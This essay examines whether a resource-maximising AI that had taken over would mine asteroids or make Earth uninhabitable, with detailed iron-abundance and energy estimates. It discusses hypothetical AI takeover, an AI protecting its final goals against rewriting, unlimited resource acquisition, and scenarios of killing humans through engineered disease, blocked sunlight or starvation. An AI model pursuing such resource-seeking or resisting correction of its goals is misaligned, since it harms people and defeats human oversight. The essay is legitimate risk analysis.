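# Whether a resource-seeking AI would move into space or make Earth uninhabitable

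## The argument that an AI would run out of easy iron and leave

A resource-seeking AI is one that tries to get as much as possible of some material, or of a product that uses it. Philosophers and AI researchers have discussed such systems since the early 2000s, mostly through the imaginary example of an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips are made of steel, which is mostly iron, so the example raises the questions of where the AI would get its iron and what would happen to the people living above it. One common answer is that humans would be fine, because the AI would use up the easily reached iron on Earth, find the rest too hard to extract, and move on to asteroids and other planets. On this view, it would have no reason to spend effort ruining Earth.

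### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in the goals they give a superintelligence. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it sets about turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in every field that matters for planning and engineering. This excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one game. Bostrom also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which can do things no one person can but are not unified enough to count as a mind.

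Bostrom chose paperclips because he wanted a completely arbitrary goal, to show that great intelligence does not have to come with humanlike motives. A year earlier, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) had used a similar example, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematics problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

Accounts differ on who came up with the paperclip example. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom's 2003 paper, while AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* attributes the first mention to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, on a mailing list for futurists. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a failure in which the builders ask for one thing and the AI's internal workings settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans,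 though many readers take the story to be about people who ask an AI for the wrong thing. The difference hardly matters for questions about mining, because either failure produces a maximiser, an agent that always prefers more of one thing, however much it has.

The writer Daniel Miessler, in *The “Resource Exhaustion” AI Problem*, gives a popular version that includes the mining. The AI covers Earth in factories, harvests the world's entire supply of iron, kills all life in its path, and only then builds spaceships to look for more. As in Bostrom's sentence, the AI finishes with Earth before it moves on. The reassuring argument also puts Earth before space, but the AI leaves much sooner, when the easily mined iron is gone and nearly all the iron is still in the ground. A capable maximiser might not begin by making paperclips. According to the essay *Prediction*, an AI that could have nearly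 all the matter in the reachable universe would do far better to start by developing much better technology than to turn Earth into the finished product.

### Why almost any goal calls for matter and energy

An AI could want a great deal of material without caring about iron itself. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including acquiring resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. With good enough technology, an AI could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers that let it think faster or for longer, backup systems, and defences around whatever it values. Even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, so long as it has nothing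 better to do. An AI that cares only about its home planet could still mine other star systems to guard it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Steve Omohundro expects such systems to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count, and to shift resources between uses until an extra unit would do equal good in any of them. Bostrom adds that an agent may not benefit from expanding if it lacks easy ways to collect resources or faces equally strong rivals.

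The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that a very advanced AI would have an endless appetite. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), he reasons that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content with what it had, and would then have no use for infinite land, water or energy. Whether that works depends on what the AI originally wants. An AI that wants to feel satisfied could easily get there by rewriting its goals, but one that wants iron will judge the rewrite by how much iron results, and it would collect less if it stopped wanting iron. Bostrom gives this as the general reason to expect an agent to protect its final goals, though he lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes a goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

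Having a mixture of goals would not obviously limit an AI's demand for resources either. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails wants air badly, but stops wanting more once there is enough. A person with enough air still wants other things, and an AI with many goals would have a use for all remaining resources if there were just one goal it could never fully satisfy.

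### The argument for human survival

*But why would the AI kill us*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an objection that many people make when they first hear the claim that an AI would kill people. Earth has little energy compared with the rest of the universe, so why wouldn't the AI leave people alone and "go mine asteroids or something"? The same reasoning can be applied to iron.

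1. The iron near Earth's surface is finite.
2. Deeper iron is costly to reach.
3. Once the easy iron is gone, space offers cheaper material than Earth does.
4. The AI therefore expands into space.
5. Making Earth uninhabitable is hard, and the AI gains nothing by it.
6. So humans survive.

The first three steps are about how hard iron is to obtain. Mining companies plan around ore reserves, the deposits they can mine at a profit with present methods, and these hold only a tiny part of the iron in the crust. Running out therefore means running out of easy iron, and the AI's next move depends on how much it takes to obtain one more tonne from each source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next tonne takes three units of energy from a mine on Earth and five from an asteroid. The AI digs on Earth. When the good deposits are gone and the next tonne from Earth takes six units, the asteroid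 is the better source. The case for asteroid iron is stronger for anything the AI wants to build in space, because escape energy, the least energy needed to lift one kilogram from a body's surface and out of its gravity, is far higher for Earth than for an asteroid.

Expanding into space looks expensive to humans partly because they launch everything from the ground. A superintelligence could instead launch a small set of machines that mine, refine and build more machines like themselves in space, without human labour. Bostrom (2012) applies the same reasoning to the stars, arguing that a single successful self-reproducing probe could be enough to obtain a large part of the observable universe.

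The argument is appealing largely because it does not require the AI to be kind. It concerns an AI that is indifferent to human survival. Such an AI would not use energy to hurt people for the sake of it, or to avoid hurting them. Yudkowsky had the latter in mind when he wrote that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

Step 5 claims that making Earth uninhabitable would be difficult and that an AI would have no motive to do it. The first claim has some expert support. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND argued in Scientific American in 2025 that people would find places to live even if an AI sped up ordinary climate change. The second claim seems sound, since an indifferent AI would not want an uninhabitable planet for its own sake. But both claims concern an AI that sets out to ruin Earth, and they don't address the damage an AI might do while pursuing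 something else.

### What both sides take for granted

Both sides of this dispute assume an AI that can run industry without humans, from mines and power stations to chip factories. An AI that still needed miners and electricians would have a practical reason to keep them alive, and the question of whether it would move into space would hardly come up.

They also assume that humans cannot stop it. Usually that means a takeover, in which AIs gain effectively all power against the wishes of the people who built them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* defines takeover similarly, excluding cases where AIs gain power by trading with humans and largely keep to the deals. The expansion doesn't require every AI to be a maximiser. Redwood Research expects fast industrial growth to go ahead even if several AIs hold some power and only a few of them want it, unless the AIs coordinate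 or the others fight to prevent it.

Whether anyone will build such an AI is unsettled. In 2003, Bostrom saw no good reason to consider the chance of superintelligence within the lifetime of people then alive negligible. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *AI and the paperclip problem* that the paperclip catastrophe depends on important further assumptions and is less likely than non-economists believe. The argument about iron assumes that such an AI exists, but a reader who thinks it never will can still ask whether the reasoning holds.

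### Four claims that are easy to run together

The six steps begin with where an AI would mine and end with whether people live. Four different claims lie along the way.

- The AI goes to space: it mines, builds or collects energy somewhere other than Earth.
- The AI leaves Earth alone: it takes no material from Earth and runs no industry there.
- Earth stays habitable: the planet can keep humans alive somewhere on the surface without sealed shelters.
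- Humans survive: extinction, the death of every human, does not happen. Mass death and loss of power are different outcomes, and either could happen without extinction.

An AI can go to space and keep mining on Earth. It could send a small factory to the asteroid belt and, in the same week, double the size of the iron mines in Western Australia. The launch would not make the mines any less useful to it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this with the way people treat chimpanzees. Humans already have plenty of land and still clear chimpanzee habitat, mostly without malice, because they can use both. Even if AIs prefer space outright, as some thinkers expect, that preference alone would not give them a reason to give up Earth.

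An AI that moves all its machines off Earth can still make the planet uninhabitable. It could build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and catch much of its light. If they block the light headed for Earth, the planet freezes. *But why would the AI kill us* describes this as a way for an AI to kill everyone without wanting anything from their bodies or the ground beneath them.

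An AI could also damage Earth before leaving. While it builds up its industry on Earth, it will produce waste heat, because nearly all energy use ends up as heat, and a planet can shed that heat only by getting warmer. The amount depends on how long the AI stays and on the doubling time, which is how long an industry's output or energy use takes to double. Ten doublings multiply energy use about a thousandfold. If the AI stayed until the heat raised Earth's surface temperature to about 330 K (57 °C), the planet would already be in a moist greenhouse, a hot state in which it starts losing its oceans to space.

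Humans can die out even if Earth stays habitable. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a rival to the first. *But why would the AI kill us* argues that getting rid of humans may be easier for the AI than protecting all its infrastructure from whatever they build next. If it killed them with engineered diseases and then left for the asteroids, Earth's climate and soil would be as good as before.

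Starvation could have much the same effect without any decision to kill. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a machine economy in which covering farmland with solar panels pays better than farming it. Food runs short, and some regions build up pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. People protest, but by then they have little money and few votes. Within a few years of the end of agriculture, most of those who remain have died of starvation or other side effects. Critch and Tsimerman group the death of almost all humans with the death of all humans, so a scenario like this one could leave some survivors.

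Humans could also survive without a habitable Earth. Redwood Research describes an AI with an extremely small motivation to keep people alive, which boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps humans in a shelter. This AI is not indifferent to humans, and they lose nearly everything but do not go extinct.

Each claim could be true and the next one false, so confidence in the first does not justify the same confidence in the last. Someone who is certain that the AI will go to space, and who gives each of the other three claims an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The 80 percent is only for illustration. Humans might also survive in other ways, such as in the shelter, so their overall chance of survival is at least as high as the product.

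## What iron costs on Earth and in space

Whether an AI would run out of easy iron and leave Earth depends on how much iron there is on Earth and in space, and how much energy it takes to get a kilogram of it in each place. Earth's ore reserves contain about 10¹⁴ kg (100 trillion kg) of iron, but the whole planet contains more than ten billion times as much, so the answer also depends on which of these amounts people mean.

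### How much iron there is

*Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey, puts the world's ore reserves at 200 billion tonnes, containing 87 billion tonnes of iron, or 8.7 × 10¹³ kg. Resources, which also include deposits companies might one day mine at a profit, contain more than 260 billion tonnes of iron.

The crust has far more, because iron is common in ordinary rock. *A reference Earth model for the heat producing elements* (2013) puts the crust's mass at 27.3 × 10²¹ kg, give or take about 18 percent. Rudnick and Gao, in *Composition of the Continental Crust* (2003), estimate that continental rock is 6.7 percent iron oxide, which works out to 5.2 percent iron. The geology site Sandatlas gives 5.0 percent in *Composition of the crust*. At 5 percent, the whole crust contains about 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of iron, 16 million times as much as the ore reserves.

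Most of Earth's iron is deeper still, in the core. In *The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet*, Wang, Lineweaver and Ireland (2017) combined earlier estimates of the core's composition with profiles of Earth's density. They found that the core makes up 32.5 percent of the planet's mass and is 82.8 percent iron, so it contains 1.6 × 10²⁴ kg of iron. The mantle, the thick layer of rock between the crust and the core, is about 6 percent iron.

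*Physicochemical controls on the compositions of the Earth and planets* (Sossi, Hin and colleagues, 2025) lists the mass and iron share of the other rocky planets and the Moon, and multiplying the two gives the amount of iron in each. It gives Earth's share as 33.5 percent, slightly above the 31.2 percent that Wang and colleagues found, so Earth contains between 1.9 and 2.0 × 10²⁴ kg of iron.

The amount of iron in the asteroid belt is less certain. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (Menichella 2026) gives the belt a mass of 2.39 × 10²¹ kg, to within about 20 percent. That figure draws on *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt* (Pitjeva and Pitjev 2018), which calculates the mass from the belt's pull on planets and spacecraft. Nobody has measured how much of the belt is iron. Chondrites, the stony meteorites that have changed least since the planets formed,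 are 18 to 30 percent iron. If the belt is similar, it contains between 4 × 10²⁰ and 7 × 10²⁰ kg of iron.

The Sun has far more iron than any of these. Iron makes up only a little over 0.1 percent of the Sun's mass, but that is more than 2 × 10²⁷ kg, about a thousand times as much as Earth has.

| Place | Iron as a share of mass | Iron (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Ore reserves | 44% of the ore | 8.7 × 10¹³ |
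| Known resources | 29% of the ore | over 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Earth's crust | 5% | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Earth's mantle | 6% | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Earth's core | 83% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Asteroid belt | 18–30% (assumed) | 4–7 × 10²⁰ |
| Moon | 10% | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Mars | 30% | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Mercury | 60% | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Venus | 29% | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Sun | just over 0.1% | over 2 × 10²⁷ |

### Two meanings of running out

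People who imagine an AI exhausting the iron at Earth's surface may mean that it has used up the ore reserves. Mines now produce about 1.6 billion tonnes of iron a year. At that rate, the reserves would last about 54 years and the known resources about 160. If an AI doubled its mines' output every year, it would use up the reserves in less than six years.

But reserves grow and shrink as prices and techniques change. Tuck notes that plants can now recover haematite, a common iron ore mineral, from the waste ponds of old mines. Iron is also not scarce at the moment. In 2025 a company idled two mines in Minnesota to reduce its stockpiles.

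An AI that had used up the reserves would still have plenty of iron in poorer rock. On average, a kilogram of iron is contained in about 2.3 kg of ore from today's reserves, about 3.5 kg from the wider resources, and about 19 kg of ordinary continental rock. The AI would have to process roughly eight times as much rock per kilogram of iron as miners do now, but the supply would be millions of times larger.

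The other meaning is that the AI has taken the iron out of the crust. This would take nearly 900 million years at the current rate, or about 30 years if nothing stopped output from doubling every year. People would lose the surface long before the AI finished. To collect 6 percent of the crust's iron, it would have to dig up all the land on Earth to a depth of 4 km, the depth of today's deepest mines. Even 6 percent is probably too high, because Rudnick and Gao find more iron in the lower continental crust than in the crust as a whole, so the rock near the surface must have less than the average.

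Farming would end much sooner. The top metre of the world's land, which includes most of the soil that crops grow in, contains roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ kg of iron. That is over 200 times the iron in the ore reserves but less than 1/50,000 of the iron in the crust.

Instead of scraping the land evenly, an AI could get the same amount of iron from pits 4 km deep with a total area of about 37,000 km², slightly smaller than Switzerland. People elsewhere might live with that if the AI had somewhere to put the waste. About 95 percent of the rock would remain after the iron was removed, and broken rock takes up more room than solid rock, so some of it would have to go outside the pits. But these pits would provide only a tiny part of the crust's iron, and an AI that insisted on the rest would have to keep widening them.

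The argument for human survival therefore works only if "running out" of iron means exhausting the ore reserves. Most of the surface could still be intact at that point, but nearly all of Earth's iron would also remain, and the AI could extract it by processing more rock. If the AI stays until the crust runs out, it will have destroyed the places where people live before it has any reason to leave.

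### How much energy a kilogram takes

An AI that runs its own mines and factories pays no wages, so the resources it uses are better measured in energy than in money. The usual unit is the megajoule (MJ), which is about what an electric kettle uses in eight minutes.

Most iron ore is a compound of iron and oxygen, and chemistry sets the minimum energy needed to separate them. Splitting 160 grams of haematite takes about 0.82 MJ and yields 112 grams of iron, so a kilogram of iron takes about 7 MJ (0.82 ÷ 0.112). Better technology can bring the energy used closer to this figure but not much below it.

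Steelmakers currently use about three times as much. *Energy use in the steel industry*, from the trade association worldsteel, gives an average of 21 MJ per kilogram of steel in 2024, down from about 50 in the 1960s. Some of that steel is made from scrap, which doesn't need to be separated from oxygen. The main route from ore, through a blast furnace, takes about 24 MJ, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Iron and steel*. So an AI starting with good ore could save perhaps two-thirds of the energy that people use now.

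Extracting iron from ordinary rock takes more energy. Most of the iron is inside silicate minerals, where a magnet cannot pull it out. One way to extract it is to melt the rock and pass an electric current through it. Melting rock takes very roughly 1.7 MJ per kilogram, so melting the 19 kg needed for each kilogram of iron takes about 32 MJ. Chemical separation brings the total close to 40 MJ. The AI could reduce this by using heat from the waste rock to warm the next batch. It would also get oxygen, silicon and aluminium from the same melt, which a growing industry could use.

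Anything that leaves Earth also needs escape energy. Per kilogram, this is GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the body's mass and radius. For Earth it is about 63 MJ, more than eight times the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of iron. It is about 54 MJ for Venus, 13 for Mars, 9 for Mercury and 3 for the Moon. The Sun holds nearly all of the solar system's iron, but its escape energy is about 190,000 MJ per kilogram, too much for any ordinary kind of mining.

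Rockets use several times the minimum of 63 MJ per kilogram because they have to lift their own fuel. An AI might do better with electric launchers, especially on the Moon, where there is no air to slow the cargo. But even a perfect launcher on Earth would have to supply the full 63 MJ, so a kilogram of steel that takes 21 MJ to make on the ground would take at least 84 MJ to make and launch into space.

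### Why the core is so hard to reach

Earth's core contains more than four-fifths of the planet's iron, and that iron is already metal. An AI that could reach it would not need to sort ore or remove oxygen.

The iron in Earth's core is hard to reach because the core begins about 2,900 km down, and the deepest hole ever drilled reaches 12 km, according to Sandatlas. At the top of the core, the temperature is around 4,000 K, more than twice the melting point of steel at the surface, and the pressure is more than a million times that of the atmosphere. Hot rock flows under that much pressure, so a shaft would tend to close up. Nor could the AI wait for the core to cool. *Geoneutrinos and geoscience* (2021) puts Earth's cooling at a little over 100 K per billion years.

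There is about 2.5 kg of mantle for every kilogram of iron in the core, which is close to the ratio in today's ore. The core would be an excellent mine if it weren't so deep. But removing the mantle would mean taking the planet apart, and nobody could live on Earth during that process.

### Metal asteroids

Collisions may have already exposed some of the iron in asteroids. Early in the solar system's history, many small bodies melted and their iron sank to the middle. Some later broke up, and most iron meteorites appear to be pieces of their cores. The AI would not have to remove oxygen from this metal, only melt it, which takes about 1.3 MJ per kilogram. *Radio Science Investigations for the Heavy Metal Mission to Asteroid (216) Kleopatra* (2025), about a proposed European mission, describes metal-rich asteroids as fairly common in the middle and outer belt, though astronomers have few observations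 of them.

The largest is Psyche, about 230 km across. *Updated IAA RAS Planetary Ephemerides-EPM2011 and Their Use in Scientific Research* (2013) gives its mass as about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ kg, or 1 percent of the belt's mass. *Early solar wind and dynamo magnetic field topology predictions for (16) Psyche* (2025) cites densities of about 3,900 and 4,200 kg per cubic metre. Solid iron is nearly twice as dense, so Psyche probably contains a lot of rock, empty space, or both.

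*The formation and structure of iron-dominated planetesimals* (Suer, Steenstra et al., 2025) cites estimates that iron makes up 30 to 60 percent of the asteroid Psyche's volume. Iron is much denser than rock, so even the low end would be roughly 10¹⁹ kg of iron. Mining that much at the current rate would take about six million years.

How easily a miner could get at the metal depends on how Psyche formed. If it is a core that lost its rock in collisions, the metal may be at the surface. Suer and colleagues modelled bodies about 200 km across and found that one that starts with enough iron and little oxygen can reach the upper estimates for Psyche without losing any rock, because its iron stays metallic instead of entering the rock. The metal could then be under a rocky layer.

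The surface of a "metal asteroid" may be less metallic than the name suggests. *The Mineralogical Connection Between M- and K-type Asteroids as Indicated by Polarimetry* (2025) predicts a mixture of silicates with troilite (a compound of iron and sulphur) or other iron-rich minerals. This would make mining only slightly harder, because separating iron from sulphur takes less than 2 MJ per kilogram of iron.

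NASA's Psyche spacecraft is on its way to collect better evidence of what the asteroid Psyche contains. NASA's *Pedal to the Metal* (2026) reported in October that the spacecraft had flown past Mars to pick up speed and was firing its thrusters towards the asteroid. According to NASA's *Psyche Mission*, it will arrive in mid-2029 and spend nearly two years in orbit.

An AI would not have to rely on Psyche, though. *Assessing the metal and rare earth element mining potential of undifferentiated asteroids* (2025) covers asteroids that never melted, which often contain scattered grains of iron-nickel metal. Their loose surface material might separate fairly easily into metal and rock, and extracting the iron and nickel at a profit seems possible in principle.

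### The belt is small

The asteroid belt has about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass, though people on both sides of the argument sometimes assume it has far more material than Earth. Earth's crust alone has more than ten times the belt's mass and probably two or three times as much iron. The Moon has at least nine times as much iron as the belt.

The belt's mass is also concentrated in a few objects. Menichella puts 39 percent of it in Ceres, the largest, and 62 percent in the largest four. Excluding the very distant and poorly understood Oort cloud, all the small bodies in the solar system, including the icy ones beyond Neptune, have less total mass than Mars.

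Earth has about half of the iron in the rocky planets, and Venus has most of the rest. Jupiter may have as much iron as Earth or more, but that iron is mixed into an enormous amount of gas, and lifting a kilogram out of Jupiter's gravity takes well over 1,000 MJ.

The claim may come from comparing the asteroid belt with Earth's ore reserves, which leave out nearly all of Earth's iron. The belt has at least four million times as much iron as those reserves, but an AI that wanted as much iron as possible would find more of it on Earth than on any other rocky body.

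### What space has to offer

Space has more sunlight, lower gravity and, in some places, exposed metal. The sunlight probably matters most for an AI that keeps growing, because Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Even at the chemical minimum of 7 MJ per kilogram, extracting all the iron in the crust would take as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in nearly 2,000 years.

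At Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel in space that always faces the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. The top of Earth's atmosphere receives a quarter of that, averaged over day and night and the whole globe, and clouds and air reflect or absorb some of it before it reaches the ground.

Low gravity makes materials easy to move. Psyche's escape energy is about 0.015 MJ per kilogram, so an object moving at 170 metres per second, slower than an airliner, would escape. Machines could also build huge, flimsy mirrors that would collapse under their own weight on Earth.

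But no single place has all three advantages. Sunlight at Psyche is about an eighth as strong as near Earth. Mercury gets nearly seven times as much sunlight as Earth, and its core makes up about two-thirds of its mass, but Sossi and colleagues estimate that its rocky layer is only 0.2 percent iron oxide. To reach the core, the AI would need to get through roughly 400 km of rock with almost no iron. Rock on Mars and the Moon has about twice as much iron as Earth's continents. Most of that iron is bound to oxygen, so the AI would still have to spend energy separating the two.

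Metallic asteroids may lack other materials that an industry needs. *Asteroid Mining to Sustain a Mars Colony* (2026) concludes that miners visiting metallic asteroids would also have to visit carbon-rich ones to make propellant for the trip back. It also cites earlier doubts that asteroid mining makes economic sense for customers on Earth.

### Where new mining would go

The choice of the next mine depends on how much energy it takes to produce one more kilogram of iron. The table gives approximate figures. Those for ordinary rock assume that the AI melts all of the rock and recovers no heat.

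| Source | Making the metal (MJ/kg) | Escape energy (MJ/kg) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ore on Earth | 7 at least, about 21 today | 63 | Lifting it into space |
| Ordinary rock on Earth | about 40 | 63 | 19 kg of rock per kg of iron |
| Rock on the Moon | about 25 | 3 | 10 kg of rock per kg of iron |
| Mercury's core | 1–2 | 9 | Roughly 400 km of rock on top |
| Metal asteroid | 1–3 | under 0.02 | Distance and weak sunlight |

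For anything the AI builds in space, asteroid metal would take far less energy than steel from Earth. Asteroid metal used close to where it is mined takes a few megajoules per kilogram, while steel brought from Earth takes at least 70, even with perfect technology. The AI would therefore switch to asteroid metal as soon as it had working mines and factories off Earth, however much good ore was still in the ground. The third step of the argument for human survival, that metal from space takes less energy once Earth's easy iron is gone, is too cautious here, because it would take less from the start.

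Iron from Psyche needs almost no energy to escape the asteroid, but to reach Earth it must then change its orbit around the Sun. The simplest energy-efficient route requires a velocity change of about 5 km per second, which adds at least 12 MJ per kilogram. Melting brings the total to about 14 MJ per kilogram. An AI with excellent technology could produce iron from good ore on Earth with less energy, so it would have no reason to import iron while such ore lasted.

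Importing iron from space could take less energy than extracting it from poor rock on Earth. Suppose that extracting a kilogram of iron takes 7 MJ for the chemistry plus 1.7 MJ for each kilogram of rock. Importing it for 14 MJ would then take less energy than extracting it from any rock with less than about 24 percent iron. If losses doubled the import energy to 28 MJ, that threshold would fall to about 8 percent, still above the 5 percent in ordinary rock. But if the AI could also recover half of the heat it used for melting, the threshold would fall to about 4 percent, and ordinary rock would take less energy than importing. The comparison therefore depends on import losses and heat recovery in systems that nobody has engineered yet.

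Imports would also be slow and would heat the Earth. The trip from Psyche takes about 16 months, and in an industry that doubles every year, a kilogram that arrives that late is worth less than half as much as one available now. Each kilogram would reach Earth with about 84 MJ of energy from its speed and its fall, four times the energy it takes to make a kilogram of steel here today, and most of it would turn into heat.

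New mining for projects in space would therefore move off Earth early, and new mining for projects on Earth might never move at all.

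## Whether going to space means leaving Earth alone

An AI would have good reasons to build in space, where metal is easy to get and sunlight is plentiful. Several writers go further and predict that machines will move there and leave Earth to humans. They argue that space has far more resources, and that Earth suits people much better than it suits machines.

### Predictions that the machines will leave

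In *Superhumanism*, a Wired profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec, Platt (1995) predicted that robots would look for energy and raw materials wherever these were cheapest and least regulated. The ideal way to do this would be "relocating some of their operations beyond planet Earth". Robots don't need air, and weightlessness doesn't disorient them. A small "seed colony" could use local ore and sunlight to build everything else it needed, including more robots.

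Moravec's prediction covers only "some" operations, and the robots still work for companies on Earth. They leave partly to avoid rules on pollution, noise and safety. That reason would disappear after a takeover, because nobody could enforce such rules on Earth. Moravec also didn't expect the separation to last. He thought that if a company went out of business and left its robots unsupervised in space, they would soon turn all the material around them into machines, overtake the robots on Earth and be tempted to use the planet as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt.

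The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, argues in the 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls* that robots would find far more to use in space than in the "thin film of biosphere" on Earth, which catches only a tiny part of the Sun's light. He expects some AIs to stay interested in life, at least until they fully understand it, but most to prefer the opportunities in space. Axios (2017) reported that he told the Guardian AIs would see "little point in getting stuck to our bit of the biosphere".

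But Schmidhuber also expects these AIs to "transform the solar system", which includes Earth. And he imagines many kinds of them, with partly conflicting goals. If 99 out of 100 left for the asteroid belt, the one that stayed would have Earth's resources to itself.

The physicist Frank Tipler is more categorical. In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), he argues that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe. He predicts that they "will leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. The comparison doesn't support his claim, because people spread across the world without abandoning East Africa, where hundreds of millions live today. Tipler also suggests that AIs might take other planets apart, but he doesn't explain why they would spare Earth.

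### Bardi's treeline

*The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay by the chemist Ugo Bardi and the AI model Claude, offers a more detailed argument from ecology. In 1934 the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of the single-celled organism Paramecium in a flask with one food supply, and one of them died out. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. Bardi thinks humans and AIs compete for land, which AIs need for solar panels and humans need for farms. In the extreme case, panels cover the whole planet and nothing biological survives.

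Species can escape competitive exclusion by living in different places. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain height on a mountain, the cold stops trees from growing and grass can grow without competing with them. Bardi expects a similar "treeline" between AIs and humans. Solar panels do badly in wet tropical forests, where clouds cut their output by 40 to 60 percent, and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. The minerals for panels and computers are limited, so AIs would put this equipment where sunlight is strongest, in deserts and, above all, in space. A panel in orbit receives about seven times as much sunlight as one at the best sites on the ground.

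The weak point in Bardi's argument is the comparison with trees. Trees can't grow above the treeline at all, whereas a solar panel under cloudy skies only produces less electricity. Suppose a panel in the Sahara takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, and a panel in Scotland takes three. If panels last 30 years, they are worth building in both places, and an AI that had filled the Sahara would move on to Scotland. It would stop at Bardi's treeline only if minerals stayed so scarce that it never had panels to spare. That seems unlikely for the panels, which are mostly silicon and aluminium, two of the most common elements in Earth's crust. But some of the minerals in computer chips are much rarer.

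Even in Bardi's scenario, the AIs that go to space would not leave Earth entirely alone. They might keep some land near the equator, and they would mine whatever humans have left in the ground. Humans would live on the cooler parts of a "mined out" planet, with a smaller population and probably simpler technology.

Earth has other drawbacks for machines. Moisture corrodes metal, and humidity and living growth degrade solar panels. Storms damage equipment, and gravity limits how large and light a structure can be. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested in an article for the Science Museum that robots may assemble huge, very thin structures in space later this century.

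These are good reasons to prefer space for many projects, but machines already work on Earth despite them. Earth also has some advantages. Geological processes have concentrated its minerals into deposits, and air and water carry heat away from machines. In space, machines can lose heat only by radiating it, and high-energy particles damage their electronics. Bardi considers both problems solvable. An AI whose machines were hampered by damp air might also dry the air instead of leaving, which would be worse for humans than if damp air had posed no problem for the machines.

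### Why the AI can use both

These predictions all rely on space being better than Earth for an AI. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* (2023) that this is the wrong comparison. He says an indifferent AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun's energy and the energy in Earth's living things, because "it can just harvest both". Each source is worth exploiting if it provides more than it takes to exploit, even if there is a larger source elsewhere.

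An AI could use Earth's iron even though lifting a kilogram into space takes at least 63 MJ, because it would need to lift only what it used in space. A maximiser that counts paperclips would value a paperclip in Australia as much as one in orbit. An AI seeking computation could run computers on Earth and send the results up by radio.

The AI would also have little reason to move the machines already on Earth. Lifting a steel digger into space would take about three times as much energy as making the steel did. It would be easier to build a new digger from asteroid metal and keep the old one working on Earth. The AI might put every new machine in space and still have a planet's worth of industry running on Earth.

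### The cost of the next tonne

Soares's test is enough if energy is the only thing the AI uses and collects. If machines are also scarce, a source must both return the energy used to exploit it and be the best available use of the machines. A more general rule is that the AI should get each new tonne from the source with the lowest marginal cost, which is what the AI must give up to obtain one more unit from that source.

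Marginal cost usually rises as more is mined from a source, because miners take the best material first. An AI that follows the rule will therefore use several sources at once, and shift its effort between them until the next tonne costs about the same from each. A new source in space replaces only the mines on Earth that cost more to run, and the AI keeps using the cheaper ones.

Suppose an AI wants iron for use on Earth and can either mine it there or import it from an asteroid. It compares the options by the machine-hours they require, including those needed to supply energy. The energy figures below are roughly proportional to the real values for good ore, imports and ordinary rock, but the machine times are invented.

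| Source of one tonne | Machine time (hours) | Energy (units) | Total hours if a unit of energy takes 1 hour | Total hours if it takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ore on Earth | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary rock on Earth | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Asteroid, including transport | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |

At first, a unit of energy takes an hour to supply. The AI has 200 machine-hours a day and spends them all on good ore, which gives it 100 tonnes, the most the deposits can produce. Once it has 800 machine-hours a day, it has 600 to spend elsewhere. Those would produce 75 tonnes from ordinary rock or 100 tonnes from the asteroid, so the AI spends them all on the asteroid and continues to mine 100 tonnes a day on Earth.

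Then solar collectors in space cut the effort needed to produce energy to a quarter. Good ore now takes up only 125 of the 800 hours. The other 675 hours would produce 150 tonnes from the asteroid or about 193 tonnes from ordinary rock on Earth. That effort therefore goes to Earth, where mining could almost triple. Mining also spreads to new places, because good ore is found in a few deposits and ordinary rock is everywhere.

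The second expansion happens only if the hours needed to supply energy fall faster than the hours needed for transport. Suppose better spacecraft cut the machine time for asteroid iron to two hours, so that a tonne took 2.5 hours in total. The AI would then leave ordinary rock in the ground but still mine the good ore, which takes 1.25 hours. Mining on Earth would end altogether only if asteroid iron took fewer hours than iron from the best ore, delivered to the same place.

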